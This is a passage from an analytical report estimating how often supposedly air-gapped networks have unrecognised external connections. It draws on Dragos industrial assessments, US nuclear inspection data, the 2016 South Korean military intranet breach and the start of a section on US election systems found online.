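In one of the 2020 cases, a customer that moved natural gas believed its network was air-gapped, but Dragos found two external connections that bypassed the intended design and ended deep inside the gas transmission systems. The connections were meant to monitor the quality and heating value of the gas and check that the exported product met its specification. The controllers that exchanged data with the outside also communicated directly with the controllers that ran the process, and some equipment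 at that level could reach the safety systems. Another customer believed its safety devices were properly separated, but Dragos found an external connection that could have let an intruder bypass several layers of protection, leaving only a software-defined division of the network in the way.

### How the definition changed

From 2021, the figures cover external connections whether or not the customer knew about them. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Insights from the Frontlines* (2023) defines an external connection as anything that communicates beyond a predefined security perimeter, or any communication from a remote location outside the company, such as a vendor's, so an approved link for a turbine manufacturer counts.

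The share fell from 70% in 2021 to 53% in 2022. Dragos suggested that one reason was the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. This makes a connection safer but doesn't remove it. If this explains the fall, the figure covered only poorly protected connections, not all connections.

Dragos (2024) reported that 20% of assessment reports for 2023 included findings on external connections. The share of sites with such connections may be well above 20%, because an inspector can see a vendor's link, judge it acceptable and leave it out of the findings. Markus Mueller, a consultant at the company, told Plant Services' *Ransomware attacks are on the rise for industry* that Dragos had examined its engagement data more deeply for that year's report, which suggests that the figures for 2022 and 2023 aren't directly comparable.

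The figures for weak separation are no steadier. They cover faults such as permissive firewall rules and "flat" networks, in which nothing separates the parts of the plant behind the first firewall. The share of assessments that found such faults fell from 50% in 2022 to 28% in 2023, and Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which announces the company's latest annual report, puts it at 81% in 2025. Plants keep their networks for many years, so the industry can't have improved and then deteriorated that fast. The customers, the counting method or both must have changed. When the share rose from 71% to 88% in 2020, Dragos denied that the industry was getting worse and pointed to the larger number of engagements. More engagements can raise the percentage if the additional customers have weaker networks, but not by themselves.

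WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share security information, reports that 83% of Dragos' water customers had "undocumented or uncontrolled" external connections in 2022, slightly more than in 2021. "Undocumented" is close to unrecognised, but operators may have been well aware of the uncontrolled connections. The sample was probably small. The share of water customers with poor separation apparently fell from 100% to 25% in 2022, and if the 83% and 25% describe the same group, it could have had as few as 12 members. Ten out of 12 gives a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 98%.

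The 83% is far higher than the roughly 7% of water utilities with a controller directly on the internet. The two figures are compatible because inspectors also count vendors' private lines, remote logins restricted to approved users, and links through the office network.

### Which way the selection runs

Critics of inspection data often object that inspectors see mostly troubled sites. The objection partly applies to McGurk's figures, because his department sent teams to companies in the middle of an intrusion, and to the Dragos data from incident response. In every incident that Dragos handled in 2020, attackers had reached the control network directly from the internet, but this finding can't be applied to companies that didn't need help after a break-in.

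The objection is weaker for the rest of the Dragos data. Robert M. Lee, the company's chief executive, said in Tech Newsday's *Few companies have visibility into their ICS/OT networks* that its clients are usually firms with a mature security strategy. The monitoring figures support him. Dragos found adequate monitoring of the control network in 46% of its 2025 assessments, while Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports the company's estimate that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have any. If both figures are roughly right, Dragos's customers are several times as likely to monitor their networks as the average operator, and unrecognised connections should be more common elsewhere.

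Other kinds of selection push the figures up. Dragos notes that its architecture reviews lean heavily towards new customers, who are at an early stage of securing their plants, and that repeat customers usually ask for a review of a different site. The yearly figures therefore don't follow the same networks over time. A plant with no outside connections also has less reason to hire a company that sells network monitoring, and that company has a commercial interest in counting problems generously. In 2022 Dragos saw fewer external connections among customers under security regulation, such as pipeline operators, than among others, so a sample with many unregulated factories will show more connections than one full of power companies.

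It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, so it is unsafe to assume, as people who raise the troubled-sites objection usually do, that the true rate is lower than the rate found in inspections.

### Why connections go unnoticed

Operators often lack the records that would reveal an unintended connection. In 51% of the incidents that Dragos handled in 2019, the customer's network diagrams were incomplete or wrong. Dragos (2025) summarised a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 31% of respondents had no central inventory of the points where people can log in from outside. Without such an inventory, an operator has little basis for believing that a site is isolated.

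SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* observes that suppliers' access often exposes a plant long before its owner realises it. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, which came to light in December 2020, attackers had planted malware in a widely used network management program. Some plants had the program without knowing it, commonly because a supplier had installed it under another name. Dragos knew of at least two global equipment manufacturers that used the compromised program over maintenance links into customers' control networks, including networks with turbine control software. An owner who had approved such a link knew that it existed but not what was running at the other end, so this report treats it as a permitted channel that carried more than the operator intended, rather than as an unrecognised connection.

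Monitoring would shorten the exposure time. According to Dragos, finding rogue connections is "nearly impossible" without it, and 90% of its 2020 customers had little or no view of the traffic inside their control networks. If a third of supposedly air-gapped networks are connected at any moment, and a clean network goes ten years on average before it gains a connection, the formula relating prevalence to exposure time implies that connections last five years on average. If a clean network goes only two years, they last one. Either figure is believable for a link that nobody is looking for, and the Dragos data are not enough to choose between them.

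### Classified government networks

Public accounts of weaknesses in classified networks are harder to turn into a failure rate because they tend not to include the number of networks checked. At the 2011 hearing, John Tierney, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled that WikiLeaks had released thousands of classified State and Defense Department documents the year before. Two internal Defense Department studies followed, which found that the department's policies against insider threats were inadequate and that it had limited ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks.

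The leak was an isolation failure in the sense that data crossed the boundary against the operator's intention. Tierney presented it as an insider threat, and an insider can carry files out without a network connection, so the case doesn't show how many classified networks had outside connections. The weak monitoring is more informative, because a department that can't reliably detect unusual behaviour also can't know how often people have taken data across the boundary. A low count of known crossings would therefore be weak evidence that crossings are rare.

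James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the same hearing that senior intelligence officials had never seen an unclassified system that had not been penetrated. The remark is second-hand, and unclassified systems are mostly online by design. It indicates how often intruders get into networks known to be connected, which is a reason to worry about any control network linked to one.

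### Is the air gap a myth?

McGurk's testimony became a main support for the argument that real air gaps no longer exist in industry. Byres (2011), in *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth*, combined it with evidence from manufacturers. Siemens had advised customers to protect a vulnerable controller with strict access controls or an air gap, but withdrew the air-gap advice a few months later. Byres suspected that the head of the company's industrial security services, who had publicly called the completely isolated control system "history", was involved in the change. He also searched the security manuals of large manufacturers and found no air gap in the text or diagrams.

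A manual describes the network a manufacturer expects customers to build, which may differ from what they have built. Manufacturers also have a reason to leave out the air gap. As a reader of the post pointed out, they sell software that connects the factory floor to the office's planning systems, and that software is of little use across an air gap.

Paul Ferguson, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro whom Byres had cited as a supporter of air gaps, replied below the post. Ferguson accepted that many businesses cannot or will not separate their networks, but called it "disingenuous" to say that separation cannot be done, and said it removes most threats. Another reader argued that air-gapped networks are so expensive that organisations reserve them for their most sensitive information, and that few security professionals ever encounter one. This is a good objection to generalising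 from personal experience, because a consultant to factories may never visit the sites that have real air gaps. It is weaker support for a water plant or pipeline operator who claims to have one, because McGurk's teams and Dragos visited those kinds of sites.

The 2020 Dragos figure is the best evidence against the strong form of the argument, that air gaps are a myth. Inspectors found external connections in a third of supposedly air-gapped networks and none in the rest. They may have missed some, but even if they caught only half of the connected networks, a third of the total would still have been isolated.

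Even if most air gaps are real, a false belief in one can be dangerous. Chris Blask, who ran a control-system security company, concluded after a two-day meeting on attacks against power systems that none of the technical flaws discussed there was as dangerous as the belief that a system is isolated. An operator who wrongly believes this won't be watching for an intruder and won't have planned a response. That is a reason to test the air gap rather than give it up.

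Some still argue that the air gap is a myth. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, concludes from the latest Dragos report that the era in which the air gap gave industry some thin protection "is officially over". However, the 81% in the Dragos report is a share of all assessments, and most of the networks it counts may belong to operators who never thought their networks were isolated.

Among industrial networks whose owners believe they are air-gapped and allow an inspection, a reasonable starting estimate is that one third have an external connection. This estimate comes from one year of one company's work at an unknown number of sites, so a true share of 10% or 70% would not be surprising. It is far higher than the few percent of controllers estimated to be directly on the internet, mainly because it includes private and indirect links that internet scans cannot detect.

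## Nuclear plants, where rules require isolation

Isolation should be more reliable in nuclear plants than elsewhere, because the law requires operators to protect critical computers and inspectors check that they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, counts 55 operating plants in the United States, with 94 reactors, and describes their critical systems as isolated from outside networks, including the internet. No public evidence contradicts that description for the most protected systems, but the NRC withholds most of the details that would show how often it is wrong.

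### The contractor's line at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer got into the computers of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It infected machines running a Microsoft database program, and each one then sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses. A copy fitted into one 376-byte packet, so receiving that packet was enough to infect a vulnerable machine.

Plant staff believed that a firewall protected their network, according to a SecurityFocus investigation summarised by OODA Loop (2003). The firewall did block the port that Slammer used. However, the NRC (2003) explained in a notice to other plants that it stood between the internet and the corporate network of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, and that a consultant's leased telephone line joined the corporate network behind it. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company, travelled down the line and spread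 through the corporate network. The plant network was linked to the corporate network, and FirstEnergy installed a firewall between the two only afterwards.

The worm's traffic began slowing the plant's computers in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the safety parameter display, which helps them follow pressure and temperature during an accident. It stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for just over six hours. The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. The display also had an analogue backup, and the reactor had been shut down for almost a year because of a hole in its lid.

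The NRC had warned plants about this kind of connection 11 months earlier, in a security order of February 2002. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. The engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002. Somebody at FirstEnergy must have let the consultant connect, so only some of the people who relied on the firewall were unaware of the line. Markey (2003), a member of Congress who questioned the NRC about the incident, wrote as if the line was there when the order went out. The notice doesn't say when the line was installed, so the plant could have been exposed for anything from days to years.

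The two systems that went down at Davis-Besse had no air gap, although the incident is often cited as proof that nuclear air gaps fail. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, the NRC said its regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have only outgoing communication. CBS News reported that the display and the process computer did not formally count as safety equipment, and the NRC told Markey that FirstEnergy had not violated its requirements. The incident is also only weak evidence that isolation protected the real safety systems, because Slammer could infect only machines with one particular database program. A safety system without that program would have escaped infection even if it had been connected.

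### What the 2009 rule and its guidance require

The NRC's 2009 cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, covers computers and networks that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness. Operators must give "high assurance" that these are adequately protected against cyberattack. eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* sets a deadline of 23 November 2009 for existing plants to submit their cybersecurity plans. Once the NRC approves a plan, following it becomes a condition of the plant's licence.

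The isolation comes mainly from the guidance. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010) offered one template for these plans, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote another, which 54 of the 55 plants use. Each template lists 147 security controls. In *U.S. Cyber Security Experiences*, Beardsley (2020) credits the NRC's guide with introducing layered protection, which places the most important equipment behind the most boundaries, and one-way gateways to protect that equipment. The guide's model has five security levels, according to Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*.

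The NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) tells inspectors that a plant may have separated its levels with firewalls, air gaps or "deterministic devices", the NRC's term for one-way gateways, so not every boundary is physical. A gateway that only sends data outward suits a regulator mainly concerned with sabotage, but it does not stop information from leaving.

An outward gateway between the plant and corporate networks at Davis-Besse would have stopped Slammer from entering through that link, regardless of what the consultant had connected on the corporate side or how badly anyone had configured a firewall. An inward gateway might have let the worm through, because Slammer needed no reply from its target. No gateway would have helped if the consultant's line had run directly into the plant network, because the hardware controls only the cable it is attached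 to.

That reasoning is based on the device's design. There is much less evidence on how gateways perform in use, because the NRC doesn't publish separate results for plants with gateways and plants with firewalls, or figures on how often staff have installed a second path around either.

### Portable devices

Staff bring software updates to air-gapped equipment on USB drives and maintenance laptops. According to NRC training slides on lessons from early inspections, these devices bypass "the air gap that protects most" of the plants' critical digital assets (the individual computers and instruments that the rule covers). Stuxnet is thought to have entered Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on such a device.

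Plants are supposed to restrict who may use portable media, record their use and check them first. The check usually happens at a kiosk, a computer that scans each drive for malware before anyone plugs it into plant equipment. The kiosk can become a weak point, because if it is compromised, every drive it checks is exposed. NRC inspectors found several problems with portable-media programmes from 2017 onwards, and Beardsley singles out doubts about whether the kiosks were protected well enough to do their job. The industry wrote new guidance on configuring kiosks, and in March 2019 the NRC agreed to accept it with changes. Most plants had adopted it by early 2020.

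### What inspectors have found

The NRC inspected the plants' first protective measures between 2013 and 2015 and their full programmes between 2017 and 2021. When about 70% of the second round was complete, Beardsley reported that every finding so far had been of very low safety significance. Regular inspections began in 2022, at first every two years.

From January 2022 to September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies under 73 controls. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined 109 initial information requests for these inspections. If each request led to one inspection, inspectors found about three deficiencies per inspection. The rate was lower in 2024 and 2025. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* lists 56 cybersecurity findings from 27 inspections in 2024, or 2.1 per inspection. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program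 for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 41 findings from 26 inspections in 2025, or 1.6 per inspection.

The drop from 2024 to 2025 may not reflect better security. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. In mid-2025 the NRC also told its inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples, and it partly attributes the fall in security findings of all kinds to its changed approach to inspection.

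These reports don't show how many findings concerned portable media or undocumented paths. The inspector general sorts the 339 deficiencies by underlying cause, such as complacency, poor training or poor documentation, not by the route an intruder could have used. The NRC (2024) discussed trends in the 2023 findings with the industry at a closed meeting, and it withholds the details of individual findings so that attackers can't use them. Two security findings at power plants in 2024 and two in 2025 were serious enough for escalated enforcement, but the public reports don't indicate whether any of the four involved computers.

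The closest thing to a public description is a set of model cases that the NRC wrote to help inspectors grade their findings. *NRC Inspection Manual Chapter 0612 Appendix E* (Lawson-Jenkins) includes an engineering workstation between two security levels with many unneeded services installed, and a device whose running software didn't match its records. Neither case is an outside connection, but the second is relevant because staff who don't know what software a device is running may also not know what that software communicates with.

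The industry objects that the number of findings makes plants look worse than they are. NEI's *Cybersecurity Inspection Insights* (2023) reports 15 minor-grade findings per 1,000 hours of cybersecurity inspection, compared with one to five in other areas, and attributes this partly to the NRC having few examples of faults too small to count. NEI represents the plants, but the inspector general's auditors found some support for the complaint when they observed an inspection where the inspectors and the operator repeatedly disagreed about how to judge particular controls. Findings can also change when NRC staff later review them in an internal forum. The total of 339 deficiencies is therefore a poor measure of danger, since many could be paperwork faults and a hidden modem might count as only one deficiency.

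### What an inspection can miss

Inspectors choose three critical systems at each plant and together spend about 70 hours on site. Operators have identified thousands of critical digital assets. Suppose a plant has 60 critical systems and one of them has an unrecognised connection. A random choice of three would include it 5% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, since inspectors choose systems by risk and the procedure directs them towards firewalls and gateways. But a contractor's modem is most likely to remain on equipment that nobody considers important, and inspectors may leave such equipment out of the sample.

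A newer inspection option could make hidden connections harder to find. An operator can attack a virtual copy of its network while NRC staff watch, and a good result cuts the planned inspection from 70 hours to about 45. Inspectors then treat the check on the plant's defensive architecture as complete. The copy must "reasonably match" the real network, but if engineers build it from the plant's records, it will omit any connection missing from them. An attack on such a copy would have tested the firewall at Davis-Besse well but would probably have missed the consultant's line.

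The NRC's Office of the Inspector General judged the inspection programme "fundamentally robust" in 2026, meaning that it has qualified staff, sound processes and enough resources. The office did not test how many faults the inspectors miss. Eight of the 24 qualified inspectors had less than a year's experience. The office's earlier *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) found that the programme lacked suitable performance measures. The 2026 procedure includes some that would help show how often isolation fails, such as the number of unauthorised portable devices connected to critical equipment and the number of undocumented configuration changes. Reporting them is voluntary, and the NRC's reports to Congress for 2024 and 2025 don't include them.

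Inspections also became less frequent in 2026, going from every two years to every three, with one contractor on the team instead of two. If inspections find every hidden connection and nobody finds one between inspections, the average connection would last a year and a half instead of one year. For a plant that goes 50 years on average between removing one connection and gaining the next, the share of time it has a hidden connection would rise from 2.0% (1/51) to 2.9% (1.5/51.5). In practice, the operator's own staff will find some connections sooner, and inspectors will miss others.

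### Chatham House and Kudankulam

The best-known evidence against nuclear air gaps is a 2015 study of civil nuclear sites by Chatham House, a London research institute. Its researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from several countries and concluded that it was a myth that all nuclear facilities have air gaps. Some sites had virtual private networks (encrypted links over the public internet) or other connections, and the people in charge had forgotten some of these or never known about them.

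The study provides direct evidence of unrecognised connections in the nuclear industry, which the American inspection reports don't, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. The 30 interviewees can't be counted as 30 plants, because several of them could have had the same site in mind. A connection somewhere on a site also doesn't necessarily reach the reactor controls, and practice may differ a lot between countries. One connected plant is enough to disprove the claim that all plants have air gaps, so the study is a good reason to reject a prevalence of zero, but it is compatible with 2% or 40%.

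India's Kudankulam plant is the main case in which isolation appears to have held during an intrusion. In October 2019, a plant official denied online reports of malware there and said an attack on the control systems was impossible because they stood alone. A day later, the state-owned operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed an infection. It said the malware was on an office computer connected to the internet, the office network was isolated from the critical internal network, and plant systems were unaffected. India's computer emergency team had alerted the operator in early September.

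The two statements don't contradict each other about the controls, although the first gave a misleading picture of the site as a whole. The account of where the infection stopped comes from the operator, which had reason to reassure the public, and its specialists may not have been able to rule out every trace on the internal network. Even if the account is correct, it covers only one intrusion. Researchers identified the malware as a spying tool, and whoever sent it may have wanted only office documents. With one intrusion and no crossing, the upper bound on the chance that an intruder in the office network reaches the controls is 95%, at 95% confidence.

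### Does engineered isolation work?

Supporters of engineered isolation can point out that a mistyped rule cannot open a one-way gateway. Nuclear operators also have much stronger reasons to maintain their boundaries than the companies McGurk's teams visited, none of which had separated its control network. Nuclear operators can lose their licences, and they must assess changes to critical equipment before making them. At both Davis-Besse and Kudankulam, the reported damage did not reach the reactor's control and protection systems.

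The argument about hardware holds for the path the hardware sits on, but it doesn't show that this is the only path. At Davis-Besse, the firewall worked as configured, but the list of connections was incomplete. The more expensive hardware barrier also depends on that list being complete.

Slow change may protect nuclear plants as much as the hardware does. Inspectors told the inspector general that most plants had not significantly changed their cybersecurity programmes since 2021. A factory that keeps adding machines and suppliers is much more likely to add a maintenance link along the way. If slow change is a large part of the explanation, the same gateway will give less protection to an organisation that rebuilds its network every few months.

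The small number of plants also limits how much a clean record could prove. Suppose, generously, that inspectors have checked all 55 American plants and found no unrecognised connection to the most protected systems. The exact 95% upper bound on prevalence is then 1 − 0.05^(1/55), or 5.3%. The bound would be higher if inspectors missed connections, or if the plants are too alike to count as separate trials. Nearly all of them follow the same template, and some companies own several.

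| Assumption | 95% upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 55 independent plants, inspectors find every connection | 5.3% |
| 55 independent plants, inspectors find half | 11% |
| Equivalent to 20 independent plants, inspectors find every connection | 14% |
| Equivalent to 20 independent plants, inspectors find half | 28% |

Repeat inspections do little to tighten the bound. Two rounds at 55 plants count for fewer than 110 independent trials, because a plant that was well wired in 2023 was probably well wired in 2025. The bound may be too cautious for the plants themselves, since they are the entire American population, and if inspectors had missed nothing, prevalence at the time of the inspections would have been exactly zero. Estimating how well the same methods would work elsewhere still requires the bound.

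If every prevalence was equally likely before any inspections, the best estimate is 1/57 (about 2%) after 55 clean, independent inspections and 1/22 (about 5%) after 20. An estimate of 2% to 5% for the most protected systems at American plants therefore seems reasonable, as long as the unpublished findings contain no such connections. That would be roughly a tenth of the one-third rate that Dragos found in supposedly air-gapped industrial networks in 2020.

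## The link left in South Korea's military intranet

South Korea's military told the public that its intranet was safe because it was physically separate from the internet. In 2016 intruders reached it through a connection at a new data centre. According to one lawmaker, maintenance workers had left in place a connector that joined the two networks for more than a year. Like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, the connection let outsiders bypass a defence that the operator trusted. But the Korean intranet was supposed to have no link to the internet at all, so this case is a direct failure of assumed isolation.

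### A "hacker-proof" network

In September 2008 South Korean media reported that an alleged North Korean agent had collected military officials' email addresses, which hackers might have used to attack the Defence Ministry. The ministry's spokesman, Won Tae-jae, replied that its intranet had no connection to the web, "so that outsiders can't approach the internal network through the Internet". *Defense Ministry's Cyber Network Is Hacker-Proof* reports that the ministry also told staff not to store military data on computers with web access and banned word processing on them. Neither rule required anyone to check that the intranet was actually disconnected.

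The following year, an officer switched a military computer from the intranet to the internet and forgot to take out a USB drive, Army Technology reports. Hackers using a Chinese internet address apparently copied an 11-page briefing on South Korean and American plans for a war on the peninsula. Won, who had given the assurance in 2008, said the briefing was not the full text of the plans.

In 2009, an officer left a drive in a computer while switching it from one network to the other. No cable joined the two networks, so isolation failed only in the sense that data crossed against the operator's intention. The failure could last no longer than the officer's session online. Still, the separation depended on a person remembering to remove the drive at every switch, and staff broke other rules about drives too. JoongAng Daily's *Cyber security ignorance* (2010) describes senior defence officials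 who lost classified information after moving files to USB drives, which the military did not allow for storing data.

### The 2016 intrusion

The Defense Integrated Data Center combines information from the army, navy and air force. Rhee Cheol-hee, a ruling-party member of the parliamentary defence committee, said in October 2017 that maintenance workers there had failed to remove a "connector jack" between the intranet and the internet. Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘Ridiculous Mistake’ To Blame For North Korea’s Theft Of Allied War Plans*, which relays Rhee's interview with The Wall Street Journal, adds that the networks were joined for more than a year. Rhee gave no date for the work, but if the link lasted until the military discovered the intrusion, it must have existed by the autumn of 2015.

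The intruders also broke into Hauri, which supplied the military's antivirus software. Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies* reports that military prosecutors concluded the intruders stole the software's source code and certificates, the digital credentials used to verify a program's origin. The date of the theft is uncertain. ETNews' *How Deep Has North Korea Hacked Into Large University Hospital In Seoul?* reports that police found a document in March 2015 that seemed to have leaked from Hauri, and that the company confirmed a break-in to an employee's computer. That break-in may have been part of the same operation or an earlier one.

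The intruders used the stolen material to get into the ministry's antivirus relay server on the internet side. *Analysis of vulnerabilities and Breaches in a network separation environment* (Choe and Lee, 2021) dates the intrusion from 4 August to 22 September 2016. During those seven weeks, the intruders crossed into the intranet at the data centre, spread malware and copied military files.

The intruders reached so many machines through the relay server. Antivirus software needs frequent updates, and a large organisation usually has one server collect and distribute them to its other computers. Those computers accept files from the server automatically, and antivirus programs normally run with extensive privileges so that they can inspect and delete other software. An intruder who controls the server can therefore send malware the same way, without breaking into each computer separately.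 The source code would have helped the intruders find weaknesses in the program, and the certificates could have made their files look genuine.

Each network allowed updates to reach its computers, and the link between the networks let the intruders get from one to the other. Without that link, they could still have infected computers on the internet side, but they would have needed another way into the intranet. If the intranet had not had a server that distributed files, they would have had to attack its computers one at a time, even after crossing the boundary.

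The ministry counted 3,200 infected computers, about 700 of them linked to the intranet, according to Arab Times. One belonged to the defence minister, Han Min-koo. *South Korea Cyber Command Hacked via "Vaccine Routing Server"* (Arsene, 2016) reports that about 20,000 military computers were connected to the relay server ("vaccine" is the usual Korean word for antivirus software). If all of those were on the internet side, the malware infected about 2,500 of them, or one in eight. The intruders may have chosen their targets, or the military may have stopped them before they infected more.

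### From denial to admission

Kim Jin-pyo, an opposition member of the defence committee, gave the first public account at the start of October 2016. He told the Yonhap news agency that hackers had attacked the relay server and that the military had since disconnected it. Security Affairs' *South Korea‘s military cyber command was hacked last month* reports that he doubted anything sensitive had leaked from the intranet, because it was separate from the server. The intruders had just got around that separation. Officials also said that the malware had affected no intranet computers and that they believed nobody had stolen any information.

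The ministry reversed its position on 6 December, just over two months after the first account and four months after the intrusion began. Its spokesman, Moon Sang-gyun, said that malicious code had spread to some intranet computers and that confidential information had leaked, according to Business Standard's *South Korea blames DPRK for military intranet hack*. Gamel (2016) describes the incident as the first such breach of the intranet. The ministry blamed North Korea, partly because it had traced the attack to an internet address in China that North Korean hackers had used before. A North Korean propaganda website denied North Korean involvement and argued that real hackers would never expose their address.

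Choe and Lee put the amount of data the intruders took at more than 170 gigabytes, while Rhee put it at 235. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data* reports that the ministry had not yet identified the contents of 182 of those 235 gigabytes. The identified data included wartime operational plans, one of them for killing the North Korean leadership. According to Proto Thema, Rhee counted nearly 300 confidential documents of lower classification.

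The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* overstates the evidence by presenting a loss of over 200 gigabytes, including the war plans, as confirmed by South Korean officials. SBS News' *North Korea 'hacked' Seoul's plans to kill Kim Jong-un* reports that the ministry would not confirm Rhee's account of the contents, and Rhee's sources were unnamed defence officials. Where the files came from is also unclear. Rhee said the intruders took them from the data centre, but investigators had said in December 2016 that the information on its server was not stolen. Choe and Lee's account, in which the files came from infected computers, would fit the investigators' statement.

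### Who left the link

The evidence that the networks were connected is stronger than the evidence about how it happened. Kim (2016) reported for the broadcaster Arirang, in *해커, 국방데이터센터 통해 軍내부망 침투…PC 3천200대 감염*, that the ministry acknowledged poor management had left the internet and intranet servers connected. Military prosecutors also found that the intruders had used a point at the data centre where the two networks were connected. The claims that a connector was forgotten and about how long it was left in place depend on Rhee's account.

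| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A connection joined the two networks at the data centre | Ministry and military prosecutors |
| Maintenance workers left a connector behind | Rhee, citing defence officials |
| The link lasted more than a year | Rhee |
| Two contractors joined the networks when they should have built them separately | The government's claim in a lawsuit that it lost |
| The intruders took 235 gigabytes | Rhee, citing defence officials |

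In October 2017 the government sued the network contractor and the antivirus supplier for 5 billion won. It claimed that they had failed to build the two networks separately, had connected the servers, and had not reported a North Korean break-in after the police told them about it. The Seoul Central District Court rejected the claim on 27 August 2020.

The court did not find either company liable, but its ruling doesn't show that military staff installed the connector. A claim for damages can fail because the claimant can't prove who did the work, the contract didn't forbid it, or the loss had other causes. The investigation also looked beyond the two companies. IBTimes UK's *North Korean hackers accessed 'war plans' detailing US military response to conflict* cites a government source who said investigators had questioned 40 people.

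The government's version also differs from Rhee's. If contractors joined the servers while building the data centre, the link began as a construction fault rather than a repair connection. Choe and Lee suggest a third possibility when they describe the case as an attack on a weakness in a "network-linking solution", a product that organisations deliberately install to move data between separated networks. The intruders would then have abused a permitted channel. The ministry's admission of poor management and the prosecutors' reference to mixed networks fit an accidental connection better. Rhee's account is the most specific, so the case can reasonably be treated as a forgotten maintenance link, though the connection may date from the original building work.

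### Why nobody removed it

When a technician joins two networks to copy files or test a server, nothing forces anyone to remove the link once the job is finished. Somebody complains if a needed cable is removed, because something stops working, but an extra cable causes no fault. The tests at the end of a job usually check that the intended machines can reach each other, and may never check whether machines that should be separate can also connect.

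A link meant to last an afternoon can then become permanent without anyone deciding to keep it. The technician moves to another site and people forget the link, while the network diagram still shows the networks as separate, as designed. If a contractor did the work, the operator may assume that the contractor removed the link, and the contractor may assume that the operator will check the work.

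Even careful staff will occasionally forget to remove a temporary link. Suppose that technicians at a large site make 20 temporary links a year and remove 99% of them on time. On average, they will forget one every five years. If each forgotten link lasts a year, the site is connected for about 18% of the time, allowing for overlaps. Raising the removal rate to 99.9% would cut this to about 2%. A daily test that reliably finds any open path would cut it to about 0.05%, even if the removal rate stayed at 99%.

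The military's controls were poorly suited to finding such a link. Choe and Lee explain that the network relied on access control, which admits only approved users and is meant to respond quickly to threats detected by other means. A server that belonged on the intranet would pass that check even if a second cable connected it to the internet. A scan from outside would probably have missed the link too, because the link lay behind the ministry's own internet-facing machines.

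Written checklists may not have helped either. Kim, Jung and Jung (2017) argued that the military should revise its list of security checks, because violations were rising despite the ministry's guidelines. An inspector can complete a list of passwords, patches and forbidden programs without tracing any cables. Kim and Park (2017), in *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security*, focused more on attitudes. They urged the military to give up its "blind faith" in the internal network and to tighten control over outside contractors and the points where the networks meet. Their criticism carries some weight because one of them worked at army headquarters. But both studies appeared after the breach became public, so they may partly reflect hindsight.

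### A year of exposure and seven weeks of use

If the link lasted exactly a year and ended when the military disconnected the relay server around the start of October 2016, it had been open for about ten months before the intruders arrived. They needed at most 49 days to cross into the intranet, infect hundreds of computers and copy the files. The intranet may have been exposed for longer than a year, because officials still believed in early October that the malware had not reached it, so they may not yet have known about the connector.

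If the 235 gigabytes were copied evenly over 49 days, the rate was about 4.8 gigabytes a day, or less than half a megabit per second. An alarm for unusually heavy traffic could easily have missed that. According to Choe and Lee, after the breach the military added tools that analyse traffic and look for covert activity and leaks.

The intruders' preparations probably took much longer than the intrusion. If the Hauri document that police found in March 2015 came from the same operation, at least 16 months passed between the break-in at the supplier and the attack on the military. An operator therefore can't assume that a link intruders haven't used within weeks will never be used. Removing the connector at any time before August 2016 would have closed this route.

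If intruders arrive at random and an open link of this kind goes ten months on average before somebody uses it, the chance of use is about 2% if staff remove the link after a week, 9% after a month and 70% after a year. The ten months comes from a single case that became known because intruders used the link, so the real average could be much longer.

For the same reason, this case can't show how common isolation failures are across military networks either. It gives only a rough figure for one network. If Rhee was right about the duration, the intranet was connected to the internet for at least an eighth of the time between the ministry's assurance in September 2008 and the disconnection in October 2016.

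Attempts to hack the ministry's information systems from abroad rose from about 4,000 in 2017 to 9,533 in 2019, with no known leak of military data, according to ministry figures in Yang's *Hackers Targeting Military Secrets... Majority from Chinese IP Addresses*. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out a leak, since the ministry also knew of none in October 2016.

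## American election systems found online

American officials had assured the public for years that election systems were never online, a claim outsiders could test by scanning the internet. Monahan, McFadden and Martinez (2020), in *Experts find nearly three dozen U.S. voting systems connected to internet*, quote Jeanette Manfra, a senior homeland security official, who told Congress in 2017 that voting machines "are not connected to the internet". In August 2019 the journalist Kim Zetter reported in Motherboard that ten security specialists had found what they believed to be 35 election systems online, nearly all of them in ten states. Some had been online for months, and some of the counties responsible did not know. A supplier had often set up the connection, as in the government's account of the South Korean data centre, but here the election offices had requested it.

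### How results were supposed to travel

All 35 systems appeared to come from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest American maker of voting machines. Its DS200 scanner counts paper ballots at the polling place and stores the totals on a memory card. Poll workers drive the cards to the county election office, which uses them to produce the official result. Some counties also send the totals by modem to get an unofficial result sooner, mainly for the news media.

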